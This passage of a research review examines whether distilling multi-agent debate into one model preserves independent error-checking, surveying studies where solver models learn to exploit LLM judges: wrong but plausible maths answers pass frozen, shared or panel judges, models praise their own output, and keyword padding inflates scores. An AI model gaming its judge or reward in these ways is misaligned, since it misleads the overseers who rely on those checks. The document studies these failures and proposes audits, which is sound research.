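A common alternative is to penalise the generator for moving too far from its starting point. Chen and Pan tried six strengths of this penalty with a shared judge. Weak penalties let quality fall, and strong ones stopped the model from learning. No run matched the anchored model's learning while keeping the external score stable. The penalty couldn't separate good changes from bad ones because the original model could already have produced the exploitative images easily.

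The failure also occurred in Show-o2, a smaller image generator with a different architecture. Its GenEval score fell from 73.0 to 69.4 with a frozen judge alone and rose to 79.2 with the full method. In both models, though, the judge gave a single score without reasoning about the image first. A language model that writes out a critique may be harder to exploit.

### More convincing, not more correct

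In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (July 2026), Zhou found the same kind of exploitation in language models. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote four answers to each problem in a set of grade-school maths problems and judged them without seeing the correct answers. Training then made the model more likely to give the answers it had accepted and less likely to give those it had rejected.

Zhou measured the effect with what he calls a hidden-anchor audit. A program compared each final answer with the dataset's answer key, which was hidden from both the solver and the judge and was not used in training. Any rise in the judge's pass rate without a matching rise in accuracy must therefore come from errors by the judge.

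On 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose slightly and the pass rate barely changed. The inflation therefore came from using the judge's verdicts as the reward, not from the training method.

Changes to the judge's weights can't explain most of this result. Zhou gave the original judge, with its weights unchanged, wrong answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 problems, it missed 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after. The number of wrong answers hardly changed, but more of them looked right. They were not longer or more elaborate than before, and many were tidy solutions with an arithmetic mistake.

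The new errors also convinced judges that had played no part in the training:

| Judge | Miss rate before training | Miss rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from one of three training runs, the one in which the panel did best. Across all three, the panel accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers after training.

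A judge from another family still helped after the model was trained on its own verdicts. Llama missed 57% of the errors, while the model itself missed 91%. Adding the other two judges to Llama lowered the miss rate only to 55%.

Zhou calls this a shared blind spot, but the rise in wrong answers accepted by all three judges seems to have come from each judge accepting more of them individually. If the judges' errors had been independent, all three would have accepted about 24% of the wrong answers before training and 47% after it. The actual figures were 44% and 55%, so correlated errors made the panel worse, especially at the start. Solutions that look plausible to one judge tend to look plausible to others, even if their remaining errors are fairly independent.

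Using the panel as the reward did not solve the problem. The share of wrong answers that the panel missed rose from 41% to 73%, and the share missed by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. The solver had learned to write answers that all three panel judges accepted, which also made its errors more likely to get past a fourth judge.

Self-reward doesn't always lead to this outcome. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as solver and judge, the pass rate rose sharply in three of five runs and hardly changed in the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same in all five.

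The size of the gap between pass rate and accuracy depends strongly on how often the solver is wrong. Let *a* be the solver's accuracy, *m* the judge's miss rate and *f* the share of right answers it rejects. The pass rate is *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*m*, and subtracting *a* gives

gap = (1 − *a*)*m* − *af* ≤ 1 − *a*.

At 20% accuracy, the gap could be at most 0.80, and Zhou measured about 0.74. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low, to leave room for many errors, by making the model answer in a short fixed format with its reasoning turned off. When the model could reason normally, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap after training was only 0.09.

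The judge was still unreliable in the run with the smaller gap, where it missed 54% of wrong answers. Out of 1,000 answers, it would have accepted about 90 of the 164 wrong ones, compared with more than 700 of about 800 when reasoning was off. Users of a more accurate model would therefore see far fewer wrong answers.

### Answering before judging

Zhou also made the judge much harder to fool. He had it work out its own answer and accept the given answer only if the two matched, rather than asking it whether the given answer looked right.

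If the solver's answer is wrong, the judge can accept it only by reaching the same wrong answer. That requires the judge to be wrong too. So if *s* is the judge's accuracy on the questions that the solver got wrong,

miss rate ≤ 1 − *s*.

The bound can be loose because a question often has many possible wrong answers. The exact miss rate is (1 − *s*) times the probability that the judge, when it is wrong, gives the same wrong answer as the solver. If the judge is wrong on 7% of these questions and matches the solver in one sixth of those cases, its miss rate is about 1.2%.

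If *s* describes the answers the judge gives during checking, the inequality holds whatever the judge has seen. Independence matters if a developer instead measures *s* in a separate test, where the judge solves the questions without seeing the solver's answers. A persuasive wrong answer could then make the judge less accurate during checking than it was in the test. A miss rate above the bound would reveal this influence.

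In Zhou's test of 128 problems, telling the judge to recompute the answer before scoring left the miss rate at 0.719. Requiring it to write down its own answer first, with the solver's answer still in view, reduced the miss rate to 0.012. Hiding the solver's answer completely worked about equally well. The same method reduced the miss rate of a Llama judge to about 0.035.

The order may not explain the whole improvement. In the ordinary judging format, the model had to give a score before its explanation and had at most 256 tokens for both, so it may not have had room to recompute anything. The acceptance rule also changed, from the judge's opinion to an exact comparison between two answers. Still, the result shows that the model knew enough to reject most of these errors but didn't use that knowledge when it judged plausibility.

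Answering first also worked as a training reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in the audit. The reward prevented the inflation, but the solver's accuracy stayed flat.

The biggest limitation is that the judge could solve 93% of the problems, while the solver, which was the same model with its reasoning turned off, solved about 20%. A distilled checker would normally use its full ability both to solve and to check. Its wrong answers would then mostly be on problems it can't solve even with reasoning, so *s* would be low. If the model would fail again on 70% of the questions it got wrong, the bound would allow a miss rate of up to 70%.

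Zhou tested this on 120 programming problems. Qwen3-1.7B, with its reasoning turned on, wrote 16 programs for each problem. Various judges chose the program they rated highest, and Zhou measured how far the judge's pass rate for the chosen programs exceeded their pass rate on the real tests. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, having it write its own solution first reduced this gap from 0.38 to 0.23. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs, the gap rose slightly, from 0.59 to 0.64. Most of its solutions were wrong, so writing another one gave it nothing useful to compare with.

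The method also needs answers that a program can compare. Two correct proofs or essays can differ in almost every sentence, so exact matching would reject good work. For such tasks, Zhou suggests that the judge could fix its criteria or write tests before reading the answer, but he did not try this.

### Which failures need shared weights

Exploitation doesn't need shared weights. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school maths problems with separate, frozen judges. In October 2026, he reported results for 12 combinations of solver and judge. None improved the solver's average accuracy on unseen problems by more than 4 percentage points at any stage, but the judges came to accept many more wrong answers. For a solver with 0.5 billion weights and an initial accuracy of 33%, the figures included:

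| Separate judge | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | Solver's accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |

With the weakest judge here, accuracy collapsed about as badly as it might with a shared judge, even though the weakest judge's weights never changed. Within each model family, the larger judge was harder to fool. Choosing a judge from a different family than the solver did not guarantee safety, since Qwen2.5-7B was harder for a Qwen solver to fool than the Llama and OLMo judges of similar size.

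One wrong answer that Qwen2.5-7B accepted closely resembles the egg problem. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28. The solver found all three numbers but added them up to 31 instead of 41. Wang's judges had to answer yes or no without reasoning. A judge that wrote out the sum might well have noticed the mistake.

Wang also trained the solvers with an answer key to check whether the training method could improve them at all. The larger solver, with 1.5 billion weights, gained about 5 points, so its lack of progress without the key came from the judges. The smaller solver showed no clear gain with the key either, but its accuracy stayed near 32%, so the steep falls in the table still came from the judges.

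Exploitation can happen even when no weights change. In Zhou's programming test, Qwen3-1.7B generated several programs and chose the one it rated best. The gap rose from 0.20 with one program to 0.59 with 16, while the share of chosen programs that passed the real tests rose only from 27% to 29%. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic prompt-rewriting system that found that a judge favoured certain keywords. The system added a standard introduction full of them to every explanation, which raised the scores without improving the content.

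Some exploits of this kind are easy to block. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes models that learn to praise their own output to influence the judge. Its training method gives such passages no credit where the correct output is fully determined. A fluent solution with one wrong sum is harder to block because it contains nothing suspicious except the error.

Staleness can also occur without shared weights, since it affects any fixed judge whose solver keeps changing. It is partly a consequence of exploitation. A judge that shares the solver's blind spots may be easier to exploit, as the judge's early overconfidence in *Soft-SVeRL* suggests, but none of these experiments compared such a judge with an equally accurate one that had different blind spots.

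Rewriting, by contrast, can happen only if training changes the judge. When the judge shares weights with the model being trained, training changes it even if the developer never trains the model to judge. The loss of ranking ability that Chen and Pan measured is the clearest evidence of rewriting, and always-yes collapse is probably a more extreme case. Using a frozen copy as the judge prevents rewriting but takes some extra memory.

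A developer can replace the judge with a vote, rewarding whichever answer most of the model's attempts agree on. The verdict still depends on the model's own weights, and training also reinforces mistakes that most attempts share. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) links collapse in this kind of training to the use of one set of weights for every problem, which means that an update on one problem also shifts the answers to others.

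The training method determines how far these failures threaten a distilled debate. A student that imitates a fixed set of transcripts has no judge to exploit or rewrite while it learns. With the step rewards that Luo and colleagues used, the student can exploit the model that scores its steps, because that model may share its blind spots. Freezing the scoring model would prevent rewriting, but only outside evidence about the student's current answers could reveal the errors that the scoring model misses. The experts who marked DeepSeek's proofs provided such evidence for its verifier, and an answer key could provide it for a sample of the student's sums.

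## What comparisons of distilled and separate checking show

Several teams have distilled a debate into one model and compared that model with the original debate. They count how many questions each system answers correctly but not how many wrong answers each one accepts, so their results are good evidence about accuracy but only indirect evidence about checking.

### What AgentArk's students gained

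In AgentArk (February 2026), Luo and colleagues trained five small open models in three ways on debates among five copies of a teacher model, filtered with an answer key. In the first method, the models imitated the transcripts. In the second, they imitated transcripts selected by a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, which chose up to three per problem that reached the right answer by different routes. In the third, they learned from step rewards.

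Over 120 experiments, distillation raised the students' accuracy by 4.8% on average, to slightly below that of the full debate. Gains averaged 4–6% on tests from the same domain as the training problems and 1–3% on other tests.

These averages hide large differences between students. The following scores are for students that learned from debates among copies of Qwen3-32B on GSM8K and then took its test:

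| Student | Before | Transcripts | Varied transcripts | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.9% | 39.0% | 48.7% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1% | 69.7% | 70.8% | 70.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 51.1% | 63.2% | 66.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.3% | 75.8% | 77.8% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.2% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 89.1% |

Gemma-7B gained 12 to 15 points, while the other students each gained 0.9 to 1.6 points from step rewards. The test has 1,319 questions, so each score has a sampling error of about 1 point. Any one of these small gains could be due to chance, although all of them are positive.

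Gemma-7B may owe its gain more to the teacher than to the debate. Qwen3-32B has more than four times as many weights and is much better at maths, so its ordinary solutions might have helped almost as much as the debates. The best control would be a student trained on the solutions of a single Qwen3-32B that never debated. Two related comparisons suggest that the debate adds little. A student that learned only from its own solutions gained 0.99% on GSM8K, compared with 1.62% for a student with step rewards from debates. Luo and colleagues also report gains after replacing the debate with self-consistency, in which several runs answer without seeing one another's work. Records of such runs contain no objections, so the student can't have learned how to object from them.

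Another experiment varied the size of the scorer that supplies the step rewards, which barely affected average accuracy on GSM8K. With the 0.6-billion-weight student, accuracy was 42.63% whether the scorer had 0.6 or 8 billion weights. With the 8-billion-weight student, it was 88.52% with the small scorer and 88.59% with the large one. These figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that the scorer's size matters more than the student's. Both scorers learned to favour steps that agreed with the debaters' consensus, so using the larger one added no better evidence about what was right.

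### What a judge's score can show about checking

Luo and colleagues did look for signs of checking. They had another language model, InternLM-2.5-20B, score samples of the students' reasoning for several qualities, including how well it verified intermediate steps and how well it located errors. The table sets these scores for Qwen3-0.6B beside the same model's accuracy after training on GSM8K:

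| Training | Verifying steps | Locating errors | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.41 | 1.97 | 41.9% |
| Transcripts | 3.48 | 2.19 | 39.0% |
| Varied transcripts | 4.04 | 2.91 | 48.7% |
| Step rewards | 4.07 | 2.78 | 42.8% |

The score for locating errors rose from 1.97 to at most 2.91, and the student with that score was also the most accurate. In the other rows, changes in the scores did not match changes in accuracy. Transcript training raised the score for verifying steps by more than a point, while accuracy fell by almost 3 percentage points. Step rewards produced the highest verification score but raised accuracy by less than 1 percentage point.

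The judge may have rewarded text that looks like checking. In the egg problem, the distilled model repeated a correct sum and wrote that its reasoning was correct. This would probably count as verification, even though there was no error to find. A score for locating errors is informative only if someone knows which errors the solution contains.

A test on TruthfulQA came closer to testing for shared blind spots, because its questions invite common human misconceptions. But the researchers measured how many words Qwen3-8B's answers shared with reference answers, and a false answer can share most of its words with a true one. One measure of this overlap rose from 0.60 to 0.66 with step rewards, which doesn't show that the model accepted fewer misconceptions.

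None of these tests measured whether a student catches the errors that the debaters caught. A developer could build such a test from the debate logs with little extra work, by setting aside problems on which one debater made a mistake and another exposed it, then giving the student the faulty solutions. If the debaters exposed 700 wrong solutions, a student that rejects 600 of them has kept most of the protection, while a student that rejects only 200 has lost most of it, regardless of its accuracy.

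Another reason for caution is that AgentArk filters its debate traces with an answer key, which removes every trace in which the debaters talked one another into a wrong answer. A real debate about an open question has no such key. AgentArk's students learned from debate and the key together, so their gains don't show what they would learn from debate alone.

The filter for the varied transcripts also drops every problem that fewer than two debaters solved. The student therefore never sees cases in which one debater was right and the other four were wrong, which is where an independent checker is most useful.

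### When agreement replaces the answer key

Two other projects trained models without an answer key, using agreement among the debaters as the reward. In *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) used six open Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Three agents debated each problem for up to five rounds. In each round, every agent had to state why its own answer might be wrong, point out a flaw in each of two other solutions, and add a new step of reasoning if it changed its answer. On GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, these rules reduced how often agents copied a wrong answer without new reasoning, from a rate of 0.28 to 0.13.

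So the debate was a fairly demanding form of critique. But the student's reward depended only on the answer that came out of it:

*r* = 2 · (1 if the answer matches the consensus, otherwise 0) + 0.5 · (1 if the format is right, otherwise 0) + 0.5 · e<sup>−*L*/120</sup>,

where *L* is the length of the response in tokens. Suppose that all three agents leave out the yellow eggs and answer 24. The debate then ends at once, because the procedure skips the critique when the first answers are identical. A student that answers 24 in 120 tokens earns 2 + 0.5 + 0.18 = 2.68. If it answers 27 at the same length, it earns 0.68.

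The last term also slightly penalizes written checking. Another 120 tokens of checking lower the reward by about 0.12, so a check raises the expected reward only if it makes a match with the consensus at least about 6 percentage points more likely. A check that exposes an error in the consensus always lowers the reward.

Accuracy on GSM-Plus still rose by an average of 8.92 points, and the trained single models beat the original three-agent debates by 2.38 points. Much of this gain didn't depend on critique. Three of the models scored an average of 4.43 points lower when trained only on problems that had led to at least one round of critique than when trained on all problems. The full set was larger, which may explain the difference, but no agent had objected to anything in the extra examples.

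A comparison from the same study bears more directly on independence. After training, Srivastava and colleagues let copies of the new models debate again. Subtracting the single model's score from the debate's score shows how much the debate added before and after training. These are the figures for GSM-Plus, with the best setting in each case:

| Model | Single model before | Added by debate before | Single model after | Added by debate after |
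|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.0% | 11.3 points | 55.9% | 0.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.8% | 6.3 points | 69.5% | 0.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.6% | 5.6 points | 74.7% | 3.0 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.7% | 5.5 points | 53.8% | 2.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.6% | 5.2 points | 66.2% | 0.3 points |

Debate added an average of 6.8 points before training and 1.4 points after it. Results on GSM8K were more mixed, and for the smallest model, debate scored below the trained single model.

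This has two possible explanations. The trained model may already avoid the mistakes that its copies used to correct, so debate has fewer mistakes to fix, which would support the view that checking survives. Or the copies may have become so alike that they no longer disagree where they should, which would support the view that independence is lost. Telling these apart would require counting how often the trained copies agree on the same wrong answer.

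### Training against dissent

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment. Three copies of a small open model answer a question, read one another's reasoning and answer again. Training then rewards the responses that gave the majority's answer and also penalises those that didn't.

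In the version that worked best for the larger models, training increases the margin

*M* = *β* · [ln(*P*<sub>new</sub>(*y*<sup>+</sup>) / *P*<sub>old</sub>(*y*<sup>+</sup>)) − ln(*P*<sub>new</sub>(*y*<sup>−</sup>) / *P*<sub>old</sub>(*y*<sup>−</sup>))],

where *y*<sup>+</sup> is a majority response, *y*<sup>−</sup> a minority response, *P* the probability that the model assigns to each, and *β* a constant, here 0.1. The model can widen the margin without making the majority response any more likely. If it makes the minority response a hundred times less likely, the margin grows by 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46.

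During training, the probability of majority responses stayed stable or rose slightly, while that of minority responses fell sharply. Most of the improvement came from penalizing minority responses. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, a set of competition problems, the debate scored 32.8% before training, 34.1% after the model had learned to imitate majority responses, and 59.7% after it had also learned to avoid minority ones.

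Many of the minority responses that training penalized were wrong. In a sample of 2,226 responses, 68.0% of the majority responses were right, compared with 28.1% of the minority ones. But when a minority response is right, the majority must be wrong, so more than a quarter of the penalties discouraged a correct objection to a wrong consensus.

When three copies of a Qwen model with 2 billion weights debated GSM8K problems, all three gave the same answer 13.4% of the time before training and 43.4% afterwards. The accuracy of the majority vote rose much less, from 49.6% to about 58%. Some of the increase in agreement came from copies that now finished their answers in time, and some must reflect better reasoning. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that the method may amplify a model's existing biases, but we can't tell from agreement and accuracy alone how many of the unanimous answers were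 wrong.

Training on the majority's answers worked about as well as training on an answer key. With the same Llama model and method, the debate's accuracy on MATH was 60.8% with majority labels and 61.8% with the key. On GSM8K, accuracy was slightly higher with majority labels, at 83.0% against 81.6%. These results don't establish that wrong majorities do no harm.

The token limit suggests a different explanation. The researchers allowed only 256 tokens per response, so the untrained models often ran out of space, and training on either kind of label taught them to finish. When Llama-3.2-3B trained on three maths datasets together, its accuracy on GSM8K rose by 10.8 points with the 256-token limit but fell by 0.2 points with a 512-token limit. Other gains remained at 512 tokens, including 11.2 points on another maths test, so the models learned more than how to keep their answers short. But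 if much of the improvement comes from finishing within the limit, errors in the majority labels can have little effect on overall accuracy and still teach the model to repeat its shared mistakes.

### How consensus training treats a shared error

An invented example shows how training on agreement can raise accuracy and remove independence together. Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions. On 800 of them, each copy is right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are slips that other copies don't repeat. On the other 200, the model has a shared blind spot, and each copy gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time. If training makes every copy always give the model's most common answer, the results are:

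| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 740 | 800 |
| Wrong answers | 260 | 200 |
| Wrong answers that a second copy gets right | 90 | 0 |

Training makes the model more accurate by removing all 80 slips, though it also removes the 20 right answers that the model used to give on the difficult questions. Before training, a second copy would have exposed about 35% of the first copy's errors. Afterwards it exposes none, so the copies can no longer check one another.

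An answer key would instead train the model toward the right answer on those 200 questions, because it would reward the one attempt in ten that was right. So the same debates can make a correct minority answer more common or eliminate it, depending on what decides the reward. An audit against a hidden answer key, like the one Zhou used for self-judged training, would show which had happened.

Real training is far from this extreme. Srivastava and colleagues found that a second round of training added little and sometimes lowered accuracy. They also found that debates between different model families beat debates among copies of one model when the models were about equally accurate. Training a student on such mixed debates might preserve more useful disagreement, but a reward for matching the consensus would still discourage a correct answer that only one debater gives.

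### Other studies also score the final answer

In several related projects, the protocol's design makes missed errors hard to see. The critics in *MADA-RL* only write updated answers, and the study computes accuracy only from the last round. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) describes debate as a way for agents with identical architectures to seek consensus, which leaves no permanent role for an opponent.

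*MAD-OPD* (2026) keeps more separation in its teaching material, which comes from debates between two teachers on code and tool use. The teachers first answer without seeing each other's work, then revise after reading both answers, and are explicitly told that they don't have to agree. The method is a form of on-policy distillation, which trains a student on text it has written itself. That could help with checking, since the feedback would address the student's current errors as well as mistakes in old transcripts.

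*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that one agent did better than several on questions that require a chain of facts, when both setups had the same budget of thinking tokens. Comparisons that give a debate many more tokens than its rival may therefore mislead. But the judge in that study's debates had to choose one of two answers, and was told to pick the closer one if both were wrong. Its miss rate can't be measured because it couldn't reject both answers.

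### The experiment that is missing

A direct test would compare the rungs of the ladder of separation on the same wrong answers. A developer would first distil a debate into a model and save a large number of its solutions. Each arm of the experiment would then check them in a different way:

| Arm | How it checks a saved solution |
|---|---|
| Different family | A model of similar ability from another developer reads the finished solution |
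| Separately trained copy | A copy of the same base model, trained only as a critic, reads the finished solution |
| Same weights, fresh context | The distilled model reads the finished solution in a new session |
| One context, written roles | The distilled model continues from its own solution with a marked critique and verdict |
| One context, no visible roles | The distilled model continues from its own solution and gives a final answer |

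In the last two arms, the developer would place the saved solution at the start of the model's own response, as Tsui did with planted errors. In the arm without visible roles, the model gives no verdict, so the developer would count an error as caught if the model changes its answer or warns the user.

All arms would need the same token budget for each solution. A single critique from the distilled model uses far fewer tokens than the 16 runs of a five-agent debate, so the developer could have the arms that use fewer tokens repeat their checks until they reach the budget. A second comparison with one check per arm would show what users get in practice, since the reason for distilling is to save tokens.

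The solutions should include planted errors, such as a changed number in a correct solution, to test whether the checker has the basic skill, and the distilled model's own errors, to test whether it has that skill where it matters. They should also include right answers and, as in the study by Jin and colleagues, errors from other solvers. Those errors should be about as hard to spot as the distilled model's own.

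The main outcome would be the miss rate on each kind of error. To calculate error correlation and coverage, the developer would also need to have the solver and every checker separately judge the same fixed set of true and false claims. Zou and colleagues compared shared with separate weights, but they measured how accurately each version judged which answers people prefer, so their results don't show how many of the solver's errors each version missed.

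The results would be easier to interpret with one more student, trained on the same number of correct solutions from a single teacher without any debate. If it checked as well as the student trained on debates, the debates would have contributed nothing beyond what ordinary distillation provides.

### How many wrong answers it would take

Small differences in miss rate require many errors. To distinguish miss rates of *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, each arm needs about

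*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> · [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

wrong answers. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For miss rates of 30% and 35%, the bracket is 0.21 + 0.2275 = 0.4375 and the squared difference is 0.0025, so each arm needs about 1,370 wrong answers.

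Existing tests are far too small for this. The best Qwen3-8B student in the AgentArk table would make only about 144 errors on the 1,319 GSM8K questions. With that many errors per arm, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 16 points or more. A solver with 80% accuracy would need to answer about 6,850 questions to produce 1,370 errors, and one with 95% accuracy would need about 27,400. Several attempts at each question would produce more errors from the same number of questions, but mistakes on the same question tend to be similar, so each adds less information.

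Giving every arm the same wrong answers reduces the number needed, because the bracketed term shrinks by 2*r*√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)), where *r* is the correlation between two arms' verdicts. About 960 shared wrong answers would be enough at *r* = 0.3, and about 690 at *r* = 0.5.

The comparison that matters most for independence needs a larger sample. It tests whether the distilled checker is worse than a separate one *particularly* on the distilled model's own errors. This means comparing two differences, so the uncertainty of all four miss rates adds up. If three of the rates are 30% and the fourth is 35%, detecting the extra 5-point loss takes about 2,700 errors per rate without pairing. Detecting a 10-point loss would take only about 680 per rate. A modest experiment could therefore detect a serious loss of independence but would probably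 miss a slight one.

The tasks also need a reliable external measure of correctness, and they must be hard enough that the model often fails. Programs with thorough hidden tests and problems with a single checkable answer would meet both conditions. Frontier models make few errors on older benchmarks, so testing them would require much harder questions than these studies used.

### Which result would support which view

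Each of the three views predicts a different pattern along the ladder. These invented miss rates are for the distilled model's own errors:

| View | Different family | Same weights, fresh context | Distilled checker in one context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking survives | 30% | 31% | 32% |
| Independence is lost | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| There was little independence to lose | 58% | 60% | 61% |

If checking remains independent after distillation, the miss rate stays low however much the solver and checker share. The distilled model should also catch its own errors about as often as it catches equally difficult errors from other solvers.

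If merging destroys independence, the miss rate rises as the checker shares more with the model whose work it checks. A jump from the different-family arm to the fresh-context arm would suggest that shared weights are the cause, while a jump from the fresh-context arm to the single-context arm would suggest that shared context is.

The third view also predicts a nearly flat line, but at a high miss rate. That result alone wouldn't prove it, because the remaining errors might be hard to see. The fixed claims would help distinguish shared blind spots from hard errors. If models from different families still make strongly correlated errors after the developer adjusts for difficulty, they share blind spots, and merging them loses little independence. If the correlation is low, the errors are just hard, and a more capable checker would catch more of them.

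The pattern could differ by task. In arithmetic, where most errors are slips, the line might stay low and flat. On questions that depend on a missing fact, it might be high and flat for models that learned from the same text. Averaging over both kinds of task could suggest a moderate loss of independence that occurs in neither, so the developer should report the results for each kind separately.
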